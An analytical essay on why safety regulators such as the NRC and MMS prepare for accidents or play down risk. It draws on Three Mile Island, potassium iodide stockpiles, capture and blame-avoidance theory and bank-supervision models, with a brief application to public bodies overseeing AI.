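# Why Safety Regulators Prepare for Accidents or Play Down the Risk, and What This Suggests for AI Oversight

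## The question, and five explanations for a regulator that does not prepare

Safety regulators are public agencies that license and inspect hazardous industries such as nuclear power, aviation and offshore drilling. They work mostly to prevent accidents, but they can also prepare to limit the harm if one happens, by stockpiling medicine, drawing evacuation zones or rehearsing a disaster. Some regulators have resisted doing so. One suggested reason is that visible preparation would lead people to conclude that a disaster is possible, and regulators would rather not give that impression. Finding out how often this has been the real reason requires looking at the historical record of several industries. The answer is also relevant to the public bodies that now oversee advanced artificial intelligence.

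The Three Mile Island accident is a plain case of missing preparation in American nuclear power. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the plant, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, suffered a partial core meltdown. By Friday, two days later, federal health officials feared that radioactive iodine might escape. They looked for supplies of potassium iodide, a cheap drug that protects the thyroid gland, and found none. According to Crane (1999), in *The NRC's "Fighter Jet Rule" on KI*, an official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rang a drug-company executive at midnight to get a production line started. The official inquiry's timetable, reproduced by Briggs (2001) in *Three Mile Island*, shows that the Mallinckrodt Chemical Company agreed shortly after 3 a.m. on Saturday to make the drug. The first bottles reached Harrisburg at about 1:30 a.m. on Sunday, the fifth day of the accident, and the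 last of 237,013 arrived the following Wednesday. According to the journal article *Potassium iodide as a thyroid blocker*, nobody had previously considered giving the drug to the population around a power reactor in an emergency. In the end nobody gave it to the plant's neighbours. The FDA notes that too little radiation escaped for them to need it.

Potassium iodide works by filling the thyroid, a gland in the neck, with harmless iodine. This leaves no room for the radioactive iodine that the gland would otherwise absorb, which can cause thyroid cancer years later, above all in people exposed as children. The American public-health agency's guidance, CDC's *Potassium Iodide (KI)*, states that the drug works best if taken within the 24 hours before exposure or the 4 hours after it. The drug protects only the thyroid, and only against radioactive iodine. It cannot undo damage, so bottles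 that arrive on the fifth day are useless against a release on the first.

### The basic terms

Prevention, such as installing a backup cooling pump, makes an accident less likely. SADC's *Key concepts*, a glossary from the regional body of southern African states, describes prevention as activities and measures that avoid disaster risks. Preparedness is what people do before an accident to limit the harm if it happens, such as rehearsing a county's evacuation. UNDRR's *Definition*, from the United Nations office for disaster risk, defines preparedness more broadly to include recovery, and lists contingency planning and stockpiling among preparedness activities.

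A pre-positioned measure is a protective measure placed in advance near the people it protects, such as potassium iodide tablets in a school cupboard. The plant's neighbours can see such measures, because the tablets, sirens and evacuation leaflets are in their schools, streets and kitchens. They can't see most prevention, such as a backup pump, which is inside the plant where engineers see it.

A regulator has a dual mandate when law or politics obliges it both to promote an industry and to police that industry's safety. The US Minerals Management Service (MMS) came close to this. It regulated offshore drilling and collected oil and gas revenue from the same companies, under political pressure to increase energy production. After the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, which released about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico, the Interior Secretary split up the agency because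 he thought its missions conflicted. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) reports that the political scientist Christopher Carrigan doubted that diagnosis. He found that American agencies with both regulatory and other duties perform worse on average, but the difficulty of coordinating different tasks might explain this. In the case of MMS, he put more weight on pressure from Congress, presidents and the public than on the agency's internal conflict. In a book on the subject, Carrigan argues that keeping the duties together sometimes works better than separating them. A dual mandate gives an agency a reason to play down a risk, but it doesn't show that the agency acted on that reason.

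Regulatory capture means that a regulator systematically prefers the industry's interest to the public's. For example, an inspectorate might waive the drills its statute requires because plant owners dislike them. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, developed a similar definition with David Moss. In an article for ProMarket, he treats capture as a matter of degree, from weak to strong. The public interest is otherwise hard to define, so he suggests judging it by the intent of the statute.

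Blame avoidance means choosing whatever exposes an official to the least blame, even when another choice would do more good. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about earning credit for popular ones, because voters feel losses more keenly than gains. For example, an official might leave an evacuation map unpublished because people would blame her for it this year, while an accident, if one ever happens, will probably happen under a successor. The same motive can also favour preparation. Crane quotes a member of Maine's advisory committee on radiation who favoured a stockpile in 1996 because, ten years later, he or she would rather have "erred on the side of caution".

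### One behaviour, five explanations

The implied-risk objection is the argument that a regulator should avoid a protective measure because taking it would signal to the public that an accident is possible. The objection depends on several assumptions, any of which can be false. People must notice the measure and infer from it that those who know the plant best consider an accident possible. That inference must change what they do, for instance by turning them against the plant or the agency that called it safe. The regulator must also foresee all this and care more about avoiding it than about the deaths or thyroid damage the measure might prevent. For example, neighbours of a reactor may have assumed all along that it could melt down, in which case a siren adds nothing to their fears, and some may feel safer for having one.

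Officials can also hold the objection for different reasons. One may sincerely fear a panic, another may want to protect the industry's reputation, and a third may want to protect her own career. All three worry more about the message a measure would send than about the measure itself.

A regulator may have bought no tablets because its officials sincerely believe that the accident will not happen, and they may never have thought about the message. Crane reports that the main argument he met against potassium iodide was that accidents are too unlikely in a country as technically advanced as the United States. A regulator that believes this has nothing to hide and does not prepare because it sees no need to.

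Officials may also have weighed the measure honestly and decided that its benefits did not justify its drawbacks. That judgement can be correct. Potassium iodide, for example, protects only the thyroid, whereas a successful evacuation protects the whole body. But an honest judgement can also rest on bad figures. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that decision-makers may have overestimated the deaths and injuries that mass evacuations cause. A planner who believed inflated estimates would have had an understandable but mistaken reason to avoid planning an evacuation.

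A regulator may also fail to prepare because it lacks authority or money, an explanation that is probably underrated. American federal policy lets the states, and in some cases local governments, decide whether the general public should get potassium iodide, according to a policy document from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. The presidential commission recommended that all local communities have the funds and technical support to write emergency plans, which suggests that some did not.

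The remaining explanation is industry pressure. Crane, who worked as a lawyer at the NRC for most of the years from 1975 to 1999, blames American policy on the drug partly on the nuclear industry's "unrelenting political pressure". He was by then a campaigner for stockpiling, and had himself had thyroid cancer after radiation treatment in childhood, so his charge needs independent support, which is hard to find in any industry. Carpenter (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, complains that several generations of researchers have shown that agencies' decisions match an industry's wishes without showing that capture is the reason. The industry's interest and the public's may have coincided. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* sets an even stricter standard, under which a critic must show that regulators abandoned the public interest because the industry asked them to. The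 scholars whose definition it discusses admit that probably no single case meets that standard without controversy.

The explanations can also overlap. A company may lobby against sirens because it thinks they frighten customers. Industry pressure is then the mechanism and the implied-risk objection is the motive, so a historian who finds evidence of the lobbying has not yet explained why the company lobbied.

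### Telling them apart

Each explanation predicts a somewhat different pattern, and four kinds of evidence help tell them apart: what officials wrote in internal documents, whether they accept the same measure when the hazard is not the industry's fault, whether they demand stricter proof for one measure than for others, and whether they act differently after an accident or under a legal requirement.

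| Explanation | Internal documents | Hazard not the industry's fault | Standard of proof | After an accident or a new legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied-risk objection | Officials discuss alarm or lost confidence | Resistance weakens | Stricter for measures the public can see | Resistance weakens, because the measure no longer carries news |
| Sincere overconfidence | Officials dismiss the accident in private as they do in public | Acceptance only if the other hazard seems likelier | Equally little interest in every measure against severe accidents | Sharp change after an accident; paper compliance with a law |
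| Honest judgement of cost | Calculations come before the decision | No change unless the odds change | The same for all measures | Change only if the accident alters the figures |
| No authority or money | Officials ask for powers or funds and fail to get them | Change if somebody else pays or gives the order | Cheap measures within the agency's powers go ahead | Change once the powers or funds arrive |
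| Industry pressure | Company letters and meetings precede the decision | Resistance weakens if companies drop their objection | Stricter for measures the industry dislikes, visible or not | Change while attention lasts, then drift back |

An explicit statement of motive is the strongest evidence of the four, especially from officials who did not expect outsiders to read it. But one memo gives only one official's reason, and a colleague who voted the same way may have had another. A file with no such statement is weak evidence against the motive Weaver describes, because officials who have that motive also have a strong incentive not to write it down.

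Protecting a plant against terrorists does not imply that it is badly run, so the threat of terrorism helps separate the hazard from the industry's reputation. According to the NRC, the Bioterrorism Act of 2002 directed the President to make potassium iodide tablets available to state and local governments, under certain conditions, for use within 20 miles of nuclear plants. This loosely fits the implied-risk objection, but Congress passed the law, so it is weak evidence of what the regulator would have accepted. Terrorism also changes the odds. Crane had pointed out in 1999 that the official estimates of accident probability covered only unintended accidents. A regulator that had weighed costs honestly could have changed its mind for that reason alone.

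Countries that prepare for nuclear accidents abroad allow a similar comparison. Crane's list of countries stockpiling the drug in 1999 includes Austria, Norway and Poland, which ran no nuclear power stations and so had no domestic operator to embarrass. But it also includes France, Germany, Sweden, Japan and Canada, which all had reactors. Having a nuclear industry therefore does not always stop a government from stockpiling, and cannot by itself explain why the American authorities held back.

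A double standard is harder to establish than critics tend to assume, because the result depends on which decisions are compared. Crane objects that American policy from 1985 weighed the cost of the tablets only against the cost of treating the thyroid disease they would prevent, and that nobody decides about polio vaccination in that way. The analogy is a fair criticism of the arithmetic but weaker evidence of motive, because different officials decide about vaccines. A comparison within one agency is better. If a regulator pays for sirens and drills but rejects tablets because accidents are improbable, overconfidence cannot be the whole explanation, since improbability would count against the sirens as well. The same comparison weakens the implied-risk objection, because a siren on a pole is at least as public as a tablet in a drawer. Advocates of that objection would have to argue that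 a medicine against cancer frightens people in a way that a siren does not.

Changes in a regulator's behaviour need the most careful interpretation. After a serious accident, an overconfident regulator learns that it was wrong, and a regulator that feared the message planning would send finds that the public has already received it. Both start preparing, and an observer cannot tell them apart. A legal requirement distinguishes them somewhat better. The presidential commission recommended that no new plant should get an operating licence until the Federal Emergency Management Agency had approved an emergency plan for the state around it. Under such a rule, the public can infer nothing about a particular new plant from its having a plan, because every new plant must have one. Officials who had worried only about the message should then stop resisting, while officials who thought planning a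 waste of money should keep complaining about it. But a new law often brings powers and funds as well, so it also removes the obstacle for an agency that had wanted to prepare all along.

### What the record leaves out

Most of the evidence about regulators' motives comes from inquiries, which governments hold after disasters. No commission investigates an agency that stocked its clinics, rehearsed its evacuation and never had an accident, so there is little record of quiet preparation. Counting the inquiries that found officials playing down a risk therefore cannot show how common this is among all regulators.

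Hindsight also shapes what investigators look for. According to *Captured by Disaster?* (Carrigan 2014), most attention after the Gulf spill went to why the industry had captured MMS and what to do about it, and much less went to the extent of the capture or how much it had to do with the spill. Hardly anyone had looked into this before the spill. The Regulatory Review reports that Congress questioned the agency mainly about revenue and gave its safety work little critical attention for most of its existence. Such a record contains little from before the disaster and a lot of criticism from after it. Comparisons between countries, or between two measures that one agency considered in the same years, are less affected because they also include cases where regulators adopted a measure.

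### Why the question arises for AI

Governments have put themselves in a similar position with artificial intelligence. Britain and the United States, among others, have set up public bodies to test or monitor advanced AI systems while counting on the same technology for growth and national advantage. An AI oversight body, with or without legal powers, may therefore have a dual mandate itself or inherit one from the ministry that funds it. Preparing for an accident might mean rehearsing what ministries would do if an AI system disabled a payments network, or keeping a plan for withdrawing a widely used model at short notice. Officials who published such a plan would be admitting to investors and voters that they might need it.

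The rival explanations also apply to AI oversight, and some may matter more there than they did for reactors. A body without legal powers cannot order a company to take part in a drill. The FDA had declared potassium iodide safe and effective by the time of Three Mile Island, but nobody has comparable proof that a given emergency measure would work against a failing AI system. That makes an honest decision not to buy one easier to defend.

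## What theory predicts about a regulator that could prepare

People can learn about the risk from a stockpile only if they know that the regulator sometimes builds one and sometimes does not. Two simple worked examples show how much they can learn, and how an official might come to refuse a measure that the public would want. The numbers in both are invented to illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates. The closest published models, discussed afterwards, deal with related cases about politicians who spend too little on preventing disasters and bank supervisors who hide a failing bank.

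### What a stockpile tells the neighbours

Suppose the public thinks there is a 20% chance that an industry is hazardous. The regulator has inspected the plants and knows the truth, but the public sees only whether it builds a stockpile of medicine. The public also knows that the regulator has a 90% chance of stockpiling if the industry is hazardous and a 30% chance if it is not, perhaps because some officials are cautious by temperament.

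Of 100 such industries, 20 would be hazardous, and 18 of those would have a stockpile. Of the 80 safe ones, 24 would also have one. That makes 42 industries with a stockpile, 18 of them hazardous, so an observer who sees a stockpile raises the estimated chance of hazard from 20% to 43%. Only 2 of the 58 industries without a stockpile would be hazardous, so seeing none lowers the estimate to 3%.

How much a stockpile raises the estimate depends on how much more likely the regulator is to stockpile for a hazardous industry than for a safe one. Here it is three times as likely. If the regulator stockpiled for safe industries with a probability of 0.6, a stockpile would raise the estimate only to 27%. If a law required a stockpile for every industry, all 100 would have one, 20 of them would still be hazardous, and the estimate would stay at 20%.

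Refusing to stockpile tablets anywhere also removes the signal about risk, because people learn nothing from an absence they expected. Officials who only want to avoid sending that signal can stockpile tablets everywhere or nowhere, but only stockpiling them everywhere would protect anybody. The implied-risk objection therefore has much more force against deciding case by case than against a general rule.

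A rule can itself reveal some information. If a legislature imposes a stockpile requirement on a single industry after a closed briefing, people may reasonably wonder what legislators were told. A rule that covers many industries, or whose purpose is unrelated to any one of them, reveals less. Governments have used the same approach when providing capital to banks. According to Morrison and White (2013), in *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance*, the American government took stakes in all the big banks during the financial crisis rather than reveal how many of them needed capital.

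Candid stockpiling does not make the public more worried on average, which weakens the objection. Across the 100 industries, 42 estimates of 43% and 58 estimates of 3% still average 20%. A regulator has reason to mind only if people's reactions are not proportional to their estimates. Suppose that neighbours demand closure once their estimate passes 30%. Candid stockpiling then brings demands for closure in 42 industries, and a flat refusal brings none. If neighbours instead demand closure at 10%, a flat refusal brings demands in all 100 industries, because everyone's estimate stays at 20%, whereas candid stockpiling still brings them in only 42. A regulator can therefore benefit from openness when its public is already suspicious, although silence suits it better when the public is fairly calm.

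Very suspicious people also learn little from a stockpile. If they already put the chance at 90%, perhaps because of a recent accident, seeing the stockpile raises their estimate only to 96%.

A higher estimate of the hazard need not make people more afraid, either, because the stockpile also reduces the harm an accident would do. When the estimate rises from 20% to 43%, the harm people should expect still falls if the measure cuts the damage from an accident by more than about 53%. A workable evacuation plan might achieve that, but potassium iodide might not, because it protects only the thyroid.

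### What preparing costs the official

In the second example, the official deciding whether to build the stockpile faces a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident during her term. If one happens and there is no stockpile, she suffers blame worth 500 units. If she builds the stockpile, she loses 2 units of support for certain, from residents it alarms and companies it annoys. Her expected blame for doing nothing is 500 divided by 1,000, or 0.5 units, which is less than 2, so she doesn't build it.

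The public would have wanted her to agree. The stockpile would spare it 10 units of harm on average (a 1 in 1,000 chance of averting 10,000 units). The total loss would be 3 units, 1 for the tablets and 2 in lost support, and the official would bear two thirds of it. But if the accident happened, the blame she suffered would be only a twentieth of the harm the stockpile could have averted.

The regulator prepares when the chance of an accident, multiplied by the blame that preparing would spare her, exceeds the support she would lose by preparing. Several changes to the numbers reverse her decision not to prepare, and one gives her more reason to stick to it.

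| Change to the example | Expected loss if she refuses | Loss if she prepares | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 2 | Refuses |
| The chance of an accident rises to 1 in 200 | 2.5 | 2 | Prepares |
| Blame for being unprepared rises to 2,500 | 2.5 | 2 | Prepares |
| A uniform rule cuts the lost support to 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Prepares |
| The law adds a certain penalty of 3 for having no stockpile | 3.5 | 2 | Prepares |
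| The public would blame a prepared agency too, by 400 units | 0.5 | 2.4 | Refuses |

The official would build the stockpile if the chance of an accident rose above 1 in 250, the blame rose above 2,000 units, or the lost support fell below 0.5 units, even if only one of these changed. A longer tenure raises the chance that an accident happens while the official is in office. An official who expected to stay long enough to face a 1-in-100 chance would have an expected blame of 5 units and would build the stockpile.

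The bottom row is easy to overlook. After a bad accident, people may blame everyone in charge, including an agency that had prepared, and some may treat its stockpile as proof that it knew of the danger. An agency has less reason to prepare if it expects less credit for having done so after an accident.

Refusing is sometimes the right choice in this example, because the stockpile is worth its total cost of 3 only if the chance of an accident is above 3 in 10,000. Below that, a perfectly public-spirited official would also refuse. Between 3 in 10,000 and 1 in 250, the official in the example refuses and the public is worse off. An outsider who sees only the refusal and doesn't know the odds can't tell whether she acted from self-interest or honestly judged that the stockpile wasn't worth its cost.

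Fox and Van Weelden (2015), in *Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst*, reach a similar result with a formal model. A policymaker who wants to keep his job can work on preventing a crisis or on things that make life better when no crisis comes. His employers, who might be voters, don't see his ability or what he worked on. They infer his ability from how things turned out, then decide whether to keep him. If the crisis is rare enough, he neglects it, even when it could be catastrophic and his employers would want him to prevent it.

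Fear of alarming people plays no part in Fox and Van Weelden's model. The policymaker neglects the crisis partly because his employers cannot see preventive work, so making it visible ought to help. Under the implied-risk objection, visibility is the problem, because preparations that people can see suggest danger. A regulator with Fox and Van Weelden's problem would therefore neglect inspections and hidden pumps before it neglected sirens, while one that feared alarming the public would leave out the sirens.

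Successful prevention is similarly hard to credit afterwards. Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025) raises the question of how much credit the captain of the Titanic would have received for avoiding the iceberg. It also mentions a critic who cited the 1980s warnings about the ozone layer as an exaggerated scare, although the disaster was avoided partly because people acted. Preparedness is a little easier to credit because people can see a stockpile, but if no accident happens, the tablets expire and look like waste.

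### Voters who re-elect politicians who spend too little

Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, show that this pattern can arise even when voters are fully rational. Preventing damage from natural disasters or climate change costs money at once and brings benefits over many years. In their model, voters do not know politicians' motives. They are certain that incumbents spend less on prevention than would be best for voters, yet they re-elect those incumbents at very high rates and would punish one who spent more.

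The result sounds perverse until one considers what extra spending might reveal about the spender. Imagine a town that suspects some mayors of building flood walls mainly to reward friendly contractors. Say that one mayor in five is of this kind and builds with a probability of 0.9, while an honest mayor builds with a probability of 0.3. The arithmetic of the stockpile carries over unchanged, and the sight of a new wall raises the suspicion from 20% to 43%. Voters may like the wall and still prefer to replace the mayor. An honest mayor who foresees this has a reason not to build. (The town is an illustration of how hidden motives can work, simpler than Gailmard and Patty's own model.)

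In this model, voters may already know about the hazard, as they usually do in a town beside a river, but preparing for it can make them suspect that the politician is rewarding friends. This limits how well the model explains a regulator's reluctance to store potassium iodide, which is cheap and would make a poor reward. The model better fits expensive measures, such as rebuilding a sea wall or buying out homes near a plant. It also concerns elected politicians, whereas most regulators face voters only indirectly, through the ministers or legislators who set their budgets.

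The prediction that voters would punish higher spending may be wrong. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, a study of surveys and election results, finds strong support for prevention and for candidates who pursue it.

### Bank supervisors who hide a failing bank

The closest thing to a formal theory of the implied-risk objection comes from bank supervision, because a supervisor's public actions can start a panic. When a supervisor knows that a bank is unsound and lets it keep operating, economists call this forbearance.

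In a 1993 paper in *The American Economic Review*, Boot and Thakor model a bank supervisor with ordinary career worries. A bank chooses how much risk to take in each of two periods. The supervisor can catch a bad choice early and order a change, and later he decides how far the bank's capital may fall before he closes it. Outsiders judge him on how well he monitors. Closing a bank suggests that he monitored it badly, so he keeps weak banks open for longer than the public interest warrants. Bankers foresee this leniency and take more risk from the start. Looking back in *Bank regulation and banking stability* (2014), Boot and Thakor write that supervisors' concern for their reputations makes their interests diverge from those of taxpayers.

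Morrison and White instead model an unselfish supervisor that cares only about the economy's total output. It licenses two banks, one after the other, and each may be sound or unsound. A good supervisor picks a sound bank more than half the time, and a bad one does no better than a coin toss. Nobody, including the supervisor, knows whether it is good or bad. Its reputation is the probability depositors assign to its being good. Depositors have no deposit insurance, but they can always put their money somewhere safe instead. The banks do not lend to each other and their investments are unrelated, so the only link between them is that the same supervisor licensed both.

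Suppose an audit reveals that the first bank is unsound. Closing it at once would lose less money than letting it run on, but depositors would conclude from the closure that the supervisor was worse at choosing banks than they had thought. We can illustrate the size of this effect by putting invented numbers into Morrison and White's formula. Depositors are 60% confident that the supervisor is good. A good supervisor picks sound banks 80% of the time. Its audits detect an unsound bank 90% of the time, while a bad supervisor's audits do so 80% of the time. A closure then lowers depositors' confidence from 60% to 40%. If they need to be 50% confident before they will use a bank, the second bank gets no deposits, although nothing about it has changed.

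Depositors also pull their money out of banks too readily from society's point of view, because they ignore the part of a bank's output that goes to its owners and, in a fuller model, to the firms that borrow from it. The supervisor takes that part into account, so it may secretly leave the first bank open if the money lost by doing so is less than the value of keeping the second bank in business.

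How the supervisor behaves depends on its reputation. A highly trusted supervisor closes the bad bank because its reputation can withstand the news. One with a middling reputation may hide the trouble. One with a weaker reputation may keep the bank open and hope it recovers by luck, since either a closure or a failure would start a run.

The conclusion reverses if a bad supervisor's audits detect an unsound bank only 20% of the time. A closure would then raise depositors' confidence in the supervisor from 60% to 73%, because finding the bad bank would be evidence of skill. The model's most useful point for other regulators is that admitting trouble does not always damage an agency. The damage depends on whether competent agencies are much more likely than incompetent ones to admit it.

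Secrecy also has a drawback in the model, because people who expect a supervisor to hide bad news are less willing to deposit their money. Morrison and White conclude that forced openness works better where the public has little faith in the supervisor, that secrecy can do more good where trust is moderate, and that the choice makes no difference where trust is high. To support their account, they note that the British bank Northern Rock suffered a run after a public announcement of emergency funding, while two other banks that borrowed in secret did not.

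A supervisor can thus hide trouble out of concern for their own career or to protect depositors. In Morrison and White's model, the supervisor admits the problem once its reputation is strong enough, so concern for the public alone can't easily explain why a highly trusted agency would still hide trouble.

A nuclear regulator is in a comparable position when it licenses a plant and then puts tablets in nearby schools. Neighbours may take the tablets as a sign that the regulator doubts its own licensing, and people near its other plants may draw the same conclusion. Unlike a bank loan, however, the tablets can't be kept secret, because families need to know about them to take them. A regulator that wanted to prepare quietly might compromise by keeping the drug in a distant warehouse, but delivering it in time would be difficult because it works best within hours of exposure.

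Regulators also send messages to the industry. In the model in Shapiro and Skeie's *Information Management in Banking Crises*, depositors may run if they think the supervisor will not rescue a bank, and banks may take too much risk if they think it will. A supervisor that can afford rescues may therefore withhold them to look tough, while one that can hardly afford them may rescue bad banks to look strong. Preparedness could create a similar dilemma if plant owners took less care because someone else had planned for their accidents. The model also predicts that supervisors run more informative stress tests, which examine how banks would cope with a crisis, when the market is already pessimistic. That agrees with the stockpile arithmetic, in which candour does the least harm when people already expect the worst.

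### Capture, blame and reputation

Capture theory applies even where there is no public to alarm. In 1971 the economist George Stigler challenged the belief that regulation serves the public. According to Texas Politics' *Capture Theory and Monopoly Control*, scholars who took this view argued that companies demanded regulation because it increased their profits, and some went on to argue that the leading interest in each industry captured its regulator. Engstrom (2013) describes the classic mechanism, in which concentrated costs and diffuse benefits give the two sides unequal stakes. A tablet programme might cost one plant owner a million dollars a year and be worth three dollars a year to each of a million neighbours. The total benefit would be three times the cost, but only the owner would have enough at stake to hire a lawyer.

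Capture does not always predict resistance, though. Companies may be indifferent to a stockpile if the state pays for it. Established firms may even welcome expensive drills and wide emergency zones, since newcomers would have to pay for them too. Moss and Carpenter reject as too stark the older view that powerful firms always buy their regulators, build barriers against competitors and ruin the public interest. They distinguish strong capture, when the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, when the regulation still does some good but less than it could. An agency that inspected reactors well but dropped the stockpile to please the reactors' owners would be weakly captured.

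The official in the worked example would not count as captured under the strict standard of proof mentioned earlier, which rests on the definition in Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). The companies are relieved when she refuses a measure worth more than three times its cost, but they did not have to ask her to refuse it.

Weaver's theory of blame avoidance better explains the behaviour of a regulator that could prepare. In *The Blame Game* (2011), the political scientist Christopher Hood sorted officials' defences into three kinds: presenting events favourably, passing responsibility to others, and choosing policies that attract little blame. An official who wants to avoid blame over a stockpile could play down the risk or leave the decision to local governments. The American policy of leaving potassium iodide to the states fits that prediction, but one would also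 expect it in a federal country where states handle most emergencies.

An official who chooses a policy to limit blame may adopt a symbolic plan, which is an emergency plan that reassures people but could not work as written. That outcome is worse than an open refusal to prepare. Suppose that in the worked example such a plan loses the official 0.1 units of support and reduces the blame after an accident from 500 to 200. The official's expected loss is then 0.3 units, compared with 0.5 for refusing and 2 for building a real stockpile. Blame avoidance therefore predicts detailed written plans but few stockpiled tablets, at least where outsiders do not test the plans. A researcher who only counted plans would wrongly record this agency as prepared.

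Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA, argues that agencies protect whatever reputation gives them power. An agency must satisfy legislators, companies, scientists and the public, who may each value something different in it. The theory's prediction therefore depends on what a regulator is known for. Engineers known for preventing reactor meltdowns may see stockpiling tablets as an insult to their work, while an agency known for caution would risk more by refusing the tablets. To apply the theory, we need to know what the agency was known for before the question of preparing came up, because it is easy to pick a reputation afterwards that fits the decision.

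### Agencies that gain from alarm

Some agencies may benefit from alarm, although the argument so far has assumed that it hurts them. William Niskanen, an American economist, argued in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that the heads of public bureaus try to enlarge their budgets. If an agency's budget depends on how seriously legislators take a hazard, its officials have a reason to stress the hazard, and visible preparations are a good way to do so.

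Suppose that in the worked example the stockpile also brings the agency 3 units of extra budget. This outweighs the 2 units of lost support, so the official builds the stockpile even if she expects no blame at all. She would also build it if it spared the public only 1 unit of harm, less than its total cost of 3. The error here is too much preparation, with tablets, exercises and warnings that are not worth their cost.

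The public can learn to discount an agency like this. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that an industry is hazardous, and they know the regulator stockpiles with a probability of 0.9 if it is hazardous and 0.8 if it is safe. Seeing a stockpile then raises their estimate to only 22%. An agency known for false alarms can therefore distribute tablets without frightening people, but they may also ignore it when it has a real warning to give.

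The incentive to exaggerate probably matters most in agencies that did not license the hazard. A civil defence office can describe a reactor accident in detail without criticising its own past decisions, and each frightening scenario is a reason to fund the office. If the agency that licensed the reactor describes such an accident, it has to explain why it granted the licence. Theory predicts that two such agencies will quarrel when they share a hazard, with the licensing agency calling a safety measure unnecessary and the emergency agency asking for more. A quarrel is easier to look for in the files than a private motive. The licensing agency may also stress a hazard when others would be blamed for it, as with a terrorist attack or an accident at a reactor across the border.

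### When to expect denial and when to expect preparation

Theory expects a regulator to deny the risk, or to leave the preparations undone, when:

- the public is fairly calm, and one visible measure could push it past the point at which it protests;
- officials decide case by case, so that each stockpile looks like a verdict on a particular plant;
- the agency licensed the plant itself, and its standing is neither so high that it can survive an admission nor so low that it has nothing left to lose;
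- accidents are rare and terms of office short, which makes the expected blame smaller than the certain loss of support;
- people would blame a prepared agency almost as much as an unprepared one;
- a few companies would bear the cost, while the people who would benefit are numerous and unorganised;
- nobody tests emergency plans, so a symbolic one is enough to quiet the critics.

It expects preparation when:

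- a law requires the measure everywhere, or punishes officials who leave it out;
- a recent accident has already convinced people of the danger;
- the hazard comes from outside the industry, for instance from terrorists or a foreign plant;
- officials expect to be in office when the accident comes, and to suffer personally for being unprepared;
- competent agencies are known to prepare and incompetent ones are not, so that preparing is evidence of skill;
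- the agency did not license the hazard, or receives more money when people take it seriously;
- established companies expect the requirement to burden their competitors more than themselves.

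## Internal documents: emergency planning around American reactors

The inquiry into Three Mile Island produced unusually direct evidence of the implied-risk objection inside a regulator. The presidential commission's lawyers took sworn testimony from NRC officials, and in a 1979 staff report on emergency preparedness they tried to explain why there had been so little planning around American reactors. They found that some officials had feared such planning would worry the public and hold back nuclear power. The attitude went back to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors until a 1974 law split it up and gave the licensing to the new NRC.

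The witnesses on this point included Peter Bradford, an NRC commissioner, and the agency's assistant director for emergency preparedness. Their testimony deserves some weight because it embarrassed their own agency, but both men spoke after the accident, when people wanted an explanation for the missing plans. Bradford had joined the NRC only in 1977, so he knew the AEC's attitudes secondhand. The assistant director's field had been badly understaffed, which gave him a reason to blame his colleagues' outlook. A memo from the 1960s would be stronger evidence than either man's recollection.

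The staffing figures are harder to dispute. In 1969, seven of the 500 to 600 regulatory staff worked on emergency planning, all of them part-time. Shortly before the accident, the NRC had about 2,500 employees, and three professionals and a secretary did this work. Only 4 of 48 reactor sites met the agency's own planning guide. *Emergency Offsite Planning and Nuclear Power Plants*, a law-journal note (Bagdasarian, 1990), reports that only 11 of the 43 states with nuclear facilities had plans that met the NRC's specifications. These figures show that planning was a low priority, but not why.

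### How the siting rules made planning look unnecessary

Part of the reason was technical. The AEC sorted reactor accidents into nine classes by severity, from trivial releases in Class 1 to the worst cases in Class 9. In a Class 9 accident, several safety systems fail in succession, the core melts, and the containment building around the reactor fails to hold in the radioactive material. The AEC considered these accidents so improbable that it ignored them when deciding where companies could build reactors.

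A company applying for a licence therefore calculated the effects of a milder event. It assumed that a large amount of radioactive material escaped from the reactor, but that the containment building stayed intact and leaked only slowly. It then drew a "low population zone" around the plant, an area with few enough people that the authorities could probably protect them in time. The zone had to be large enough that a person at its outer edge, staying there while the whole radioactive cloud passed, would receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body. (The rem is a unit of radiation dose, and 25 rem is about 80 times what an American receives from natural sources in a year.)

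Under this method, a tighter building or a better filter lowered the calculated dose and so allowed a smaller zone. At Three Mile Island the zone had a radius of 2 miles, and the NRC's rules required no planning beyond it. On the third day of the accident, the NRC initially advised Pennsylvania to evacuate people out to 10 miles, an area 25 times as large as the zone. The governor instead advised pregnant women and preschool children within 5 miles to leave.

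An official could follow the siting rule and neglect planning without thinking about the public's reaction. But the rule also made a wider plan awkward to propose. Proposing to plan out to 10 miles meant asking the agency to prepare for a Class 9 accident, which it had treated as not worth considering at every site it had approved. A plant's opponents could have quoted such a plan at the licensing hearing. Officials who began with honest confidence in the engineering could therefore acquire a reason to fear what a plan would imply, which makes the two motives difficult to separate.

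### Confidence, alarm and missing powers

The commission's legal staff blamed the neglect mainly on confidence in engineered safeguards, and also on fear of causing alarm. Bagdasarian, drawing on a 1984 article by the political scientist Richard Sylves, gives the same main cause. The federal government and the industry expected plant safeguards and NRC rules to make accidents much less likely, and the government used that expectation to justify lax regulation.

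According to the same article, supporters of nuclear power also made a more elaborate version of the implied-risk objection, arguing that emergency planning alarms people needlessly because a mass evacuation is not feasible. If an area cannot be evacuated, a plan causes fear without any benefit, and refusing to write one is sensible. But that is also a reason not to build a reactor there at all, as a county on Long Island later argued.

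Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated the consequences of a severe reactor accident in 1957. In 1964 and 1965 it revised the estimates for the much larger reactors that companies were then planning, and the results were worse. The AEC did not publish them, and the working papers became public only in 1973. Withholding the study suggests that officials were already worried about alarming the public, but it doesn't show that their confidence was insincere, because they could have believed that an accident would be catastrophic and still believed that it would not happen.

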